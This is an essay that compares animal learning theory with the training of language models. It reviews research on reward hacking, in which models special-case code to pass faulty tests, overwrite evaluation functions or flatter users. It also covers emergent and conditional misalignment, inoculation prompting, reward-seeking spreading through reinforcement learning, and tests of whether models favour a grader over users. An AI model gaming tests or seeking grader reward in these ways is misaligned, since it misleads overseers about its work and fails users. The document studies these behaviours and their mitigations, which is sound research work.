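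ANCCR predicts this, because sugar that arrives without A weakens the record that A comes before sugar. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons each time sugar followed B, the mice kept the memory of A. A third group received the rewarded B trials only after it had stopped licking for A, and it lost the memory too. Hidden-cause models, such as that of Gershman and colleagues, predict that this group would keep the memory.

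Neither side has yet explained all of the other's results. The preprint suggests that rewards after one tone can keep an animal responding to another, because the animal generalizes between them. Such generalization might also explain why cued water left licking for odour A unchanged in the earlier experiment, though it would not by itself correct ANCCR's prediction about dopamine.

Others think both sides neglect timing. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that behaviour depends on how much information a cue gives about when reward will come. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one, so adding more pairings to a session doesn't increase total learning. The experimenters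 explain this with a retrospective model. Comparisons of two contingencies should therefore keep the spacing of rewards the same.

According to all of these theories, pairing a cue with reward is not enough for an animal to learn an association, but the theories differ on how to break one. An experimenter can lower the contingency by giving the cue without reward or by giving reward without the cue. If the retrospective model is right, only giving reward without the cue erases what the animal learned.

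### Yoked animals

Adding free rewards changes how much reward a learner receives as well as what reward depends on. A *yoked control* receives exactly what its partner receives, at the same times, whatever it does. In Seligman and Maier's 1967 learned-helplessness experiment, one dog in each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel with its head. The yoked dog's shocks ended at the same moment, but pressing its panel had no effect. A day later, most of the yoked dogs failed to learn to escape shock by jumping a barrier. The dogs that had controlled their shocks learned as well as dogs that had not been shocked before.

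Russell Church pointed out a flaw in this design in 1964. Outcomes can come at moments when they affect the animal that controls them more than they affect its partner. Suppose food makes a rat livelier only when the rat is hungry, and rats press a lever only when hungry. Every pellet then makes the rat that controls the food livelier. If its partner is hungry half of the time, independently of the first rat, only half of the partner's pellets have this effect. The first rat ends up livelier even if neither has learned anything about the lever. Testing more pairs doesn't average out the bias, because it always favours the animal in control.

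### Yoked copies of a language model

Schulz (2026) answers the objection in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* by yoking two copies of one language model. The copies start with identical weights, so apart from the manipulation they differ only in random draws of answers and rewards, which don't systematically favour either copy.

Schulz used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and trained only part of its last four layers. In each game, the model chose A or B twice, and it had already learned to answer B and then A. In Experiment 1, this sequence gave the contingent copy a 90 per cent chance of a reward of 1, and any other sequence gave it a 10 per cent chance. The yoked copy received the contingent copy's rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Choosing B first reduced either copy's reward by 0.2, to represent the effort of pressing the panel. Schulz trained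 the copies with REINFORCE on eight plays at a time, using the average reward of the other seven as the baseline for each.

After 64 updates, Schulz kept only the weights and trained both copies on a version of the game with new answer symbols. Each copy learned each of the four possible sequences in separate runs. A copy's gain was its average score during this training minus its score beforehand. The table gives the differences in gain, in percentage points of expected reward after costs. The last three rows come from eight new starting models, which Schulz trained independently.

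| Comparison in Experiment 1 | Difference in gain | Positive in |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent minus yoked | 4.02 | 8 of 8 pairs |
| Contingent minus yoked, new starting models | 3.24 | 8 of 8 models |
| Contingent minus copies with no reward learning | 3.81 | 8 of 8 models |
| Yoked minus copies with no reward learning | 0.56 | 6 of 8 models |

The contingent copies had learned to learn faster. The yoked copies had lost little or nothing, since the interval for their difference runs from −0.22 to 1.50. The dogs showed the opposite pattern, since those without control did much worse than dogs given no shocks. The advantage also appeared in Qwen3-1.7B, at 3.90 points in all four pairs of twins from separate starting models. For two of the four target sequences, the contingent copies began behind their twins and overtook them within four updates. Both kinds of copy eventually reached the same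 level.

Experiment 1 had one serious confound, in that control also changed what the copies practised. The contingent copies gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies in 634. Schulz trained further copies on the contingent copies' answers without the rewards, and these gained 3.35 points more than copies with no reward learning. Practice alone could therefore account for most of the benefit.

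Experiment 2 removed this difference. In each of 16 pairs, both copies trained on the same prewritten answers in the same order, with two rewards in every batch of eight plays and no costs. The contingent copy was rewarded whenever the answers were B then A, which happened twice in each batch. Its twin was rewarded on two plays chosen without regard to the answers. Both copies then learned a new task with three options and three answers in a row, from correct examples instead of rewards. Over the first eight updates, the contingent copies gained 8.67 percentage points more probability than their twins, and they gained more in all 16 pairs. They also started 2.92 points ahead. The gain excludes this lead, but a higher start can still affect how fast a probability rises.

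The two copies may have diverged because of the update rule. With two rewards in a batch of eight, a rewarded play has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, and an unrewarded play has one of 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. In the contingent copy, every batch pushes towards the same sequence. In its twin, a quarter of the plays of any sequence get 0.86 and three quarters get −0.29, so the pushes average zero. The contingent copy may learn faster later because it had 64 consistent updates, whatever made them consistent. Schulz leaves this possibility open, and the practice-only copies in Experiment 1 suggest that consistency may be enough. Training a third copy in Experiment 2 on correct examples of B then A, with updates of similar size, would help settle the question.

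In Experiment 1, Schulz also traced the contingent copies' advantage to their slopes, which give the effect of a small weight change on each answer. He built a linear approximation of each copy from its slopes and current answers, and before the new training began, this predicted how much faster the contingent copies would learn. The predicted advantage almost disappeared when he gave both twins the starting model's slopes, and it reversed when he exchanged the twins' slopes. An ordinary evaluation of the copies' answers would not have shown the difference.

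The yoked copies' behaviour during the game may be the most useful result for the accounts of reinforcement. The copies began by favouring B then A, and rewards were so frequent that this sequence brought them a net reward of about 0.69 each time. A rule that strengthens an answer in proportion to the reward that follows it would have kept them answering B then A. Instead they moved mostly to answering A twice, which brought the same rewards and avoided the penalty. REINFORCE should produce this shift, because it responds to the difference an answer makes to the reward. Schulz chose the algorithm, so the result confirms how it works but isn't evidence about which rule an animal follows.

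Schulz measured how quickly the copies learned a later task and did not test whether they wanted reward. The faster copies could have had no representation of reward, since changed slopes are enough to explain their advantage. An experimenter would need the belief test to find out whether they had one.

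## Changing what the agent is thinking about when reward arrives

In Schulz's second experiment, two copies of a model practised the same answers and only the rewards differed. An experimenter could instead keep the behaviour and rewards the same and change what the learner sees or thinks as it acts. The robot might use the bin every time, but think about the rubbish in some episodes and the button in others. The active-cognition account predicts that each press will strengthen whichever thought the robot was having, while the reward-prediction account predicts a gain only for a thought that makes presses more likely.

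Ivan Pavlov found an animal version of this effect, which psychologists call *overshadowing*. If a bright light and a faint tone always come on together before food, the animal learns mostly about the light. It responds to the tone less than an animal that heard only the tone before the same number of meals, although the tone predicted food equally well for both.

Overshadowing rules out only a rule that gives every active cue the same credit. The Rescorla-Wagner rule accounts for it with α, which represents how noticeable a cue is. If αβ is 0.3 for the light and 0.1 for the tone, their strengths level off at 0.75 and 0.25 when the two are trained together, while a tone trained alone would reach 1. Policy gradient gives a similar result, because a stronger input gets a larger weight change and the gradient shrinks once the two cues together have made the action nearly certain. Thorndike's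 version of the active-cognition account can explain the result if the light drew attention away from the tone. The desire account also fits, because an animal that wants food needs only one good signal.

Thoughts in written reasoning also differ in prominence. A 40-token remark about the grader, for example, gets eight times as many token updates as a 5-token remark about variable names. Comparing the same thought under two conditions is therefore safer than comparing two different thoughts.

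### Honest code with suspicious reasoning

Azarbal, vgillioz and Alex Turner (turntrout) kept a language model's final answers honest but changed the reasoning that came before them in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that treated the faulty case specially, which they counted as a hack.

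To collect training data, they told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing its code, and said it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. It hacked 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem to find honest ones, used an AI judge to remove the remaining hacks, and then found two or three more by hand. This left 146 responses with honest code.

They then trained two versions of GPT-4o-mini to reproduce these responses, one with the instruction to pass the tests and one on the same problems without it. On new problems of the same kind, the first version hacked less than before training, but the second hacked significantly more, nearly as much as a version trained entirely on hacks with the instruction left in. That comparison probably makes the effect look larger than it is, because a model trained on hacks that always come with the instruction may learn to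 hack only when told to.

The reasoning in the responses suggests an obvious explanation. Half of the 146 responses mentioned test cases, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. One response pointed out that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, and discussed a workaround, but still ended with correct code.

Turner had suggested in advance that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour, and he said the result supported the view that reward reinforces earlier computations. The filter acted somewhat like a reward, since it kept honest responses and discarded the rest. But the responses came from one prompt and the training used another, and this difference can make a thought more common even if the thought has no effect.

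### Why copying can spread an idle thought

Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests in 10 per cent of its responses, and an instruction raises this to 50 per cent. If the thought has no effect on whether the code is honest, filtering for honest code leaves the thought in 50 per cent of the remaining responses. A model that learns to reproduce these responses without the instruction will have the thought 50 per cent of the time, up from 10.

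If the experimenter had generated the responses without the instruction, the thought would have been in 10 per cent of them both before and after filtering, so training would not have changed its frequency on average. The whole increase therefore comes from changing the prompt.

Even a thought that makes honest code less likely can spread in this way. If it lowers the chance of honest code from 90 to 60 per cent, filtering leaves it in

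0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40 per cent

of the responses, which is still four times its usual rate. *On-policy* training, in which the model learns from responses it has just generated under the training prompt, would have the opposite effect. If honest code earned reward, REINFORCE would make the thought rarer, because its contingency with reward is −0.3.

These numbers can also explain why hacking rose. If the model still hacks in 40 per cent of responses with the thought and 10 per cent of those without it, its overall rate rises from 13 to 22 per cent. But if a model already has the thought 60 per cent of the time, copying the same responses lowers its rate from 28 to 22 per cent. Azarbal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot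 before training. In every model, leaving out the instruction still led to more hacking than keeping it.

GRPO would have learned nothing from these 146 responses alone, because they all earned the same score. The experiment therefore shows that copied reasoning can change behaviour, but it does not show how reward assigns credit to reasoning.

The experiment doesn't quite show that the written thoughts were responsible, either. Models can sometimes pick up traits from text by a similar model even when the text has no visible connection with the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. The results in other models suggest this wasn't the whole cause, but hacking rose most in GPT-4o-mini, so it may have contributed. The model may also have learned the persona of an assistant that cares about tests without being asked. Readers proposed training on the code alone or rewriting the reasoning,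 and the experimenters agreed both would be valuable. If hacking still rose without any reasoning in the data, copied thoughts couldn't be the explanation.

The active-cognition account is about computations inside the network, and one reader raised a further difficulty for it. Training on a line of reasoning makes the model more likely to write those words again, but the easiest way to do that may be to strengthen a different computation from the one that first produced them.

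### Inoculation prompting

If removing an instruction can make a trait spread, adding one might limit the spread. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. In another run, they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test. The model then almost never answered in Spanish, but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

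Every training response was in Spanish in both runs, so a rule that strengthens whatever is active predicts equal amounts of Spanish afterwards. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. When a model learns to copy one of two options, training raises that option's logit in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. If GPT-4.1 would answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time without the instruction and 95 per cent with it, the instruction reduces that factor from 0.99 to 0.05.

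This is much like blocking. The instruction already predicts Spanish, as the first cue in Kamin's experiments already predicted the outcome, so little error remains to drive learning. Another of their experiments comes closer to Kamin's procedure. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Prompts that depended on the new association worked as inoculations after this training but not before. The error here is in predicting text rather than reward, so the result supports error-driven learning in general but not the reward-prediction account specifically.

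A persona seems to explain some of their other results better. Models trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, sometimes start to misbehave much more widely, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues also produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour in both cases, and in a model trained on reward hacks, though all three models kept their narrow habits. Liking recorder solos isn't evil, so the model apparently inferred a character from the answers, and the instruction gave it another explanation for them.

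The method has also worked with reinforcement learning. When developers presented reward hacking as acceptable during training, models still learned to hack, but the hacking no longer led to wider misalignment. This is close to the manipulation we want, since the hack is the same and only its meaning to the model changes. One possible explanation, based on the active-cognition account, is that thoughts of wrongdoing were no longer active when reward came. It is equally possible that the model learns less about what kind of assistant it is when it hacks with permission.

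Inoculation fails if the prompt doesn't elicit the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that the more strongly a prompt elicits a trait, the better it inoculates against it. In the paper's own tests, the usual prompts often failed to elicit harmful behaviour, perhaps because the models refused. The experimenters tried ten rewordings and chose one that asked for a villainous and wicked advisor.

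An inoculated trait can also come back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions may only hide emergent misalignment until certain cues appear in the context. Tan and colleagues saw an example of this when they told an inoculated model "You write insecure code" during testing. Its answers became broadly misaligned, although that sentence had not appeared in its training and didn't ask for broad misalignment. A defender of Turner's revised claim can therefore say that training strengthened the trait, but only in certain situations.

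A possible confound is that any instruction present throughout training may become a cue for everything the model learns alongside it, so removing it would weaken good and bad habits alike. This may be why inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also reduced its use of capitals. But this can't explain everything, because in the insecure-code experiment, a placebo instruction with similar wording but no mention of errors in the code did not prevent emergent misalignment.

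*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) provides further evidence that models learn when a trait applies. The experimenters used the instruction only for examples that showed the unwanted trait, and included clean examples without the instruction. When they replaced some of the clean examples with ones that showed the trait, on average the trait leaked more into ordinary behaviour at every error rate they tried. At the highest rate, leakage increased in all six set-ups.

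### Recontextualization

The perfect-labels procedure also works in reverse. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025) describes a method that generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains the model as if it had produced them under a more permissive one. The conference version reports that this prevented four kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, and overwriting the function that evaluates the code.

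Azarbal said that recontextualization reduced misbehaviour even when the test prompt encouraged it, and that the relative reduction was largest there. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to behave well until a prompt encouraged it not to. In the discussion of the post, a reader pointed out that when the experimenters used GRPO with a strong monitor, recontextualization lowered both the training reward and the true reward compared with standard training. The experimenters replied that training reward still rose significantly, and by more than it did under other restrictions strong enough to prevent the misbehaviour.

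With a group-average baseline, changing the prompt affects idle thoughts differently from copying. Let q be a thought's frequency under the generating prompt. If the program neither corrects for the change of prompt nor divides by the standard deviation, the expected change in the thought's logit is roughly

q(1 − q)(s₁ − s₀)

This is the earlier formula with q in place of p. On average, training does not strengthen an idle thought, even if the generating prompt has made it common. But a hack that earns reward spreads more slowly if the prompt makes it rare. If discouraging the hack cuts its frequency from 30 to 2 per cent, the expected change is about eleven times smaller. Recontextualization may therefore work partly by reducing how often training rewards the hack, without weakening any thought about hacking.

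### Reinforcing the model's own reasoning

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model with about 500 billion parameters, provides the clearest large-scale evidence about on-policy training. Before reinforcement learning began, the company measured how often a behaviour occurred and how much better it scored than the alternatives. The advantage, g, is the difference in reward divided by the spread of rewards within a group of attempts. If a behaviour occurs in a share π of responses, its log-odds should change at a rate proportional to g × π(1 − π). A behaviour with no advantage should stay at its starting frequency.

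The company fitted one constant on a single run and reused it for the others. A matching equation for reward predicted how much each component of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. An estimate based only on the best score among several attempts had a correlation of 0.46. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink when the reward function changed. These results are consistent with a rule based on contingency, but the 0.79 correlation is for rewards and doesn't show that an idle thought remains unchanged.

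Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* seems to disagree. It simulates an agent with two ways of thinking that earn the same reward and a third that usually fails. Whichever successful way starts out more common increases its lead over the other for as long as the agent still sometimes uses the third. The simulation also includes an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that produce identical behaviour in training. Which of these is more common at the start affects how the agent behaves in new situations, but not how its scores improve during training.

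The two models agree once we specify what a thought's advantage is measured against. As in the daydream example, both successful ways of thinking score above average while the failing one still occurs, so neither has zero advantage. A test of an idle thought should therefore either allow only two thoughts or compare the idle thought with another idle one that starts at the same frequency. Geodesic suggests teaching a model a harmless quirk, such as calling bugs goblins in its reasoning, and varying how often the quirk appears before reinforcement learning.

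Useful thoughts can also fail to spread if they are too rare. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models that had to learn when to switch away from a rule. At the highest switch frequency tested, the useful thought spread in 9 of 10 runs when the algorithm compared groups of 4 or 16 attempts, but in only 3 of 10 with groups of 64 on the same budget. Because runs of the same configuration could end differently, a researcher who found no growth in one run could easily mistake a useful thought for an idle one.

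### When reward-seeking might take over

The model in *Physics of RL* (2026) asks when reasoning about reward should spread through a whole training run. It treats each response as either reward-seeking or not. In one environment, meaning one kind of training task, the average reward is

z × x + (1 − z) × y

where z is the share of reward-seeking responses, x is their average reward and y is the average reward of the others. The model calls x the reward-seeking skill and y the local skill, because what the agent learns without thinking about reward may not carry over to other tasks.

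Reward-seeking spreads while x is greater than y, but both skills improve with practice. If reward-seeking is rare at first, the agent gets nearly all its practice without it, and y may catch up with x before reward-seeking spreads. Reward-seeking can also start with no advantage and spread because x improves faster. Such a difference might arise in the way it did when Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in some of its training examples to be shorter and less formulaic. The model's initial score on conversations didn't change, but it then rose much faster during reinforcement learning.

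The third ingredient is transfer between environments. If thinking about the grader on one task makes the agent think about it on others, every task adds to the same habit. Other habits have transferred this way. After Reflection AI trained its model on tasks that sometimes required follow-up questions, the model began asking unnecessary ones in unrelated conversations.

In a simplified version of the robot example, reward-thoughts start at 1 per cent, raise the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.6, and have a learning rate of 0.1. On one task, they would need about 3,600 updates to reach 50 per cent. If the robot learns to do equally well without them in 1,000 updates, they will have reached at most about 1.4 per cent when their advantage disappears.

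Suppose the robot trains on 20 tasks, and each update to its reward-thoughts applies fully to all of them, but its local skills don't transfer between tasks. The reward-thoughts reach 50 per cent after about 180 updates per task, long before the robot can do without them. If they had started at 0.1 per cent, the robot would have needed about 190 tasks for them to spread as quickly.

The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar relationship. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments are needed for it to take over, and the relationship is nearly linear on a log-log plot. The post therefore predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, but only if reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do.

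The post presents its prediction as an untested hypothesis and describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help an agent that does think about reward. Readers pointed out that reward-seeking might have drawbacks, and that other abilities, such as arithmetic, also transfer widely. If the useful general skills have nothing to do with reward, diverse training could favour those skills over reward-seeking.

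To test the model, the post proposes giving small language models a measured advantage from reward-seeking and using supervised training to make reward-seeking more common at the start. The experimenter would then train copies on one task or several and check whether reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting frequency when there are more tasks. The test would tell us about transfer, but it assumes that reward-thoughts spread because they are useful.

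### An idle reward-thought against a useful one

The most direct way to check that assumption is to make the same thought about reward useful to some copies of a model but not to others. Suppose a small language model always begins its reasoning with one of two sentences, a remark about the grader 20 per cent of the time and a remark about the problem the rest of the time. Each problem comes with a note that gives one of two answer formats. The experimenter has trained the model to follow the note only after the remark about the grader. After the remark about the problem, it picks a format at random.

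The remark about the grader helps some copies, whose grader accepts only the format in the note, but makes no difference for others, whose grader accepts both formats. A third set also has a grader that accepts both formats, but gets harder problems. The last two columns give the expected gain for the remark in each episode, at the start of training and with a learning rate of 1.

| Copies | Success after grader remark | Success after problem remark | Gain under literal active-cognition rule | Change in logit under REINFORCE |
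|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful remark | 80% | 40% | 0.16 | +0.064 |
| Idle remark | 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Idle remark, harder problems | 48% | 48% | 0.096 | 0 |

As in Rescorla's experiment with shocks, the first two sets receive the same number of pairings. Reward follows the remark about the grader equally often in both, and the sets differ only in how often reward comes without the remark. The third set receives the same total reward as the first, so the experimenter can check whether the amount of reward explains the result.

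The design works only if the idle remark has no effect on whether the model succeeds. To check this, the experimenter should force fresh copies of the model to begin with each remark in turn and compare their success rates. The experimenter should repeat the check during training, because the useful remark also becomes idle if the model learns to follow the note without first mentioning the grader. Every response must come from the prompt used in training, since changing the prompt could introduce copying.

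A fourth set of copies can show that the two kinds of training differ. The experimenter would ask the model to think about the grader more often, keep only the successful responses, and train the fourth set to reproduce them without that request. The idle remark should become more common in this set but not, on average, in the on-policy copies. If it doesn't become more common in the fourth set, the training may be too weak to change how often the remark appears, and a lack of change in the other copies would mean little.

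If the remark spreads only when it is useful, the literal active-cognition rule fails for written thoughts. We would expect this from REINFORCE, but the experiment would still test whether the formula holds in a real network, where many thoughts share the same weights. If the idle remark also spreads in most copies, the experimenter should repeat the test with a remark about goblins. If that remark spreads to a similar extent, the result would point to the training algorithm or the remark's position. If only the remark about the grader spreads, thoughts about reward may have some advantage that the forced comparison missed.

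## Changing what reward is worth, or what is believed to earn it, after training

A remark about the grader can become more common in a model's reasoning because it is useful, even if the model does not value the grader's score. The desire account is about what a trained agent acts for, so experimenters test it after training. They change something the agent values or believes, then observe how it acts before it can learn from the results.

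The test has to come before any new learning because habits also change when rewards keep arriving. If an experimenter makes food pellets disgusting, a rat that presses a lever because it wants the pellets should press less from the start. A rat that presses out of habit will also press less once pressing has earned it a few of the disgusting pellets. If each pellet weakened the habit by 5 per cent, twenty would reduce it to 36 per cent of its original strength, and the two rats would soon behave alike.

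Experimenters therefore run the test without delivering pellets. Pressing declines without pellets, but it should decline in the same way in a comparison rat whose pellets still taste good. Any difference between the two rats must come from what they knew before the test began.

### Making the food unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran two experiments of this kind, now called outcome devaluation:

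1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind free, whatever they did. In the first experiment, the two foods came on separate days. In the second, they alternated within each session.
2. One group of rats then learned an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other group learned an aversion to the free food.
3. Both groups went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.
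4. In later tests with food available again, Adams and Dickinson checked that the two aversions were about equally strong.

In both experiments, the rats that had learned an aversion to the food they worked for pressed the lever less than the other rats. All the rats had pressed the lever, eaten both foods and learned an aversion, so a general effect of the treatment can't explain the difference.

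The literal active-cognition rule predicts equal pressing, because both groups had earned rewards for pressing in the same way. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the same if pressing depends on the lever's strength V. If V was 1 in both groups at the end of lever training, it was still 1 at the test, because the rats learned the aversion later and without pressing. The result counts against any learner that stores only how much reward to expect. A learner that also stores *which* food to expect can combine that with the food's current value, and then behaves as the desire account predicts.

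### Tasting the food again

A rat may keep pressing a lever for food because it hasn't yet discovered that the food is unpleasant. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats pressed a lever for sugar in a single session and were then made ill by one injection of lithium chloride. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again between the illness and the test. But Rescorla found that responding dropped even without the extra taste.

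Balleine and his co-authors suspected that the difference depended on how close an action was to the reward. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half the rats were injected straight after the session and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. Once the sugar water returned, they quickly cut back on both. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar water again before the test reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

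An experimenter who had recorded only the first action would have reported a habit. But the same rats seemed to perform the next action for the sugar, and another taste of it was enough to make them cut back on the first action too. Similarly, a robot that keeps acting the same way after being told something new about the trainer's button may have accepted the information but not yet applied it to the action being tested.

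### A cue for salt

An outcome can also become more valuable, as salt did for the sodium-depleted rats in Robinson and Berridge's experiment, described earlier. Those rats jumped on a lever they had previously shrunk from, without learning anything new about it. If they had stored the lever's value as a single negative number, they should have kept shrinking from it, because multiplying that number by any positive factor for appetite leaves it negative. They seem to have kept some record that the lever went with salt, which was now worth having.

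Berridge traces the explanation to Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's bodily state at the time. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes an earlier experiment in which rats had no chance to taste salt while salt-depleted until after the crucial test. It also describes rats that had drunk a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt and, when later depleted, sought out that liquid without the salt.

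These rats didn't need the extra taste that the sugar rats needed. Balleine and his co-authors think that reward cues directly influence the actions closest to the reward, while earlier actions depend on what the animal has learned the outcome is worth by experiencing it. Approaching a salt cue would be one of the closest actions. But this division doesn't always hold, because *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* cites evidence that salt-depleted rats also work harder for salt before they have had a chance to relearn its worth.

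An immediate change in behaviour therefore rules out a single stored value, but doesn't show that the animal acts on a belief about what its action will bring. The salt came after the lever appeared, whether or not the rat nibbled the lever. Rescorla's experiments were a better test of such a belief. His rats could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, and after he paired one of the foods with illness, they cut back on the action that had earned it. Since the lever and chain could have become cues for the foods, a stricter design would have the animal push a single lever left for one food and right for the other.

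### Overtraining and the failure to produce habits

Rats usually work less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, as De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Psychologists define a habit by this persistence. The amount of practice isn't the only factor, because Bouton's rats still pressed to get the pellet rather than out of habit after more than a thousand rewarded presses. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also notes that the effect of overtraining in animals does not always replicate.

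When de Wit and colleagues wrote, only one published experiment had found that more training made people less sensitive to devaluation. It compared 16 people who had trained for one day with 15 who had trained for three. After eating their fill of a snack, the three-day group responded more for it than the one-day group did. Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits in five experiments, two of which repeated the original task. More training did not reduce sensitivity to devaluation in any of them.

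In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. A square on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. Some students had two training trials with each square, and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. Anyone who kept pressing that wrist's pedal would be showing a habit. Neither wrist was shocked during the test, but the students didn't know this.

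The students may never have formed a habit, since 33 trials is far less practice than everyday habits involve. Or they may have formed one and suppressed it, because it is easy to keep a foot still for a few trials after hearing that the shock is gone. De Wit and colleagues had planned for at least 24 people per group, enough for about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original. A larger sample would not have helped if the task allowed students to suppress the habit deliberately.

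Later studies of people have had mixed results. In *Investigating habits in humans*, people reported that their responses felt more automatic with repetition, but the responses didn't become less sensitive to a change in the reward's value. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports in its title that a different task induced habits.

A weak treatment causes the opposite error. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that when devaluation doesn't work properly, experimenters mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Suppose 100 people each work only for snacks they still want, and the treatment puts only 60 of them off the snack. The other 40 will keep working for it, and an experimenter who assumes the treatment worked will conclude that those 40 are acting out of habit. De Wit and colleagues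 guarded against this in the shock experiment by asking the students afterwards how sure they had been that the shock was gone.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

It is hard to make reward unpleasant for a language model. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed models' beliefs about what earns reward. The easiest way is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognize the test. When they tried this, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its answer alone would have looked like loyalty to users.

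They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model to predict invented documents written as though some claim were true. Each claim had about 4,600 documents, including style guides, meeting transcripts and training manuals. The documents described what somebody rewards or prefers, but never showed an AI system complying, because the model might then copy that behaviour. Most of the claims concerned Python habits that make little difference to whether a program works, such as using single or double quotation marks, or building a list with a loop or a one-line comprehension.

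Højmark and colleagues first gave each model documents about only one authority. In models they had trained to please a known authority, behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' reasoning showed that they were inferring what their own authority wanted from documents about another. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. It can also make a helpful model look like a reward-seeker, because the model may assume that users like whatever the grader rewards.

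The test gives the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is how much more often the first copy writes comprehensions than the second does. A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

A simple model shows what the gap can reveal. Let *a* be the logit for writing comprehensions without either preference, and let *g* and *u* be the pull of the grader's and the users' preferences. The two copies then have logits of

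a + g − u and a − g + u

and the gap between them is 2(g − u). It is zero if the model ignores both authorities, but also if both pull equally hard. A model could therefore be very sensitive to its beliefs about the grader and show no gap. Training two more copies in which the authorities agree would give a second gap of 2(g + u). Adding the two gaps and dividing by four would isolate *g*, provided the model didn't infer that other authorities agreed as well.

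### Testing the method on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. To make each version, they told the original model to serve one authority, kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that authority looked like its own aim, and trained a copy of the model on these edited runs.

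On short Python problems, every version favoured the authority it had been trained to please. In the comparison between the grader and users, for example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 percentage points towards the grader on comprehensions. The method did less well on three other sets of coding tasks, where the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and training moved the gap towards users on all four sets. That seems reasonable, but it means a change in the gap after training is more trustworthy than the sign of any one gap.

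The documents also weakened the preference the experimenters were trying to measure. Before reading them, the three versions chose the action their authority preferred in 67 to 72 per cent of held-out conflicts. Afterwards they did so in 37 to 46 per cent, still about three times as often as they sided with either of the other two authorities. An experimenter who finds a small gap should check whether the documents have reduced an existing preference.

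### Reward-seeking during the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest snapshots, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

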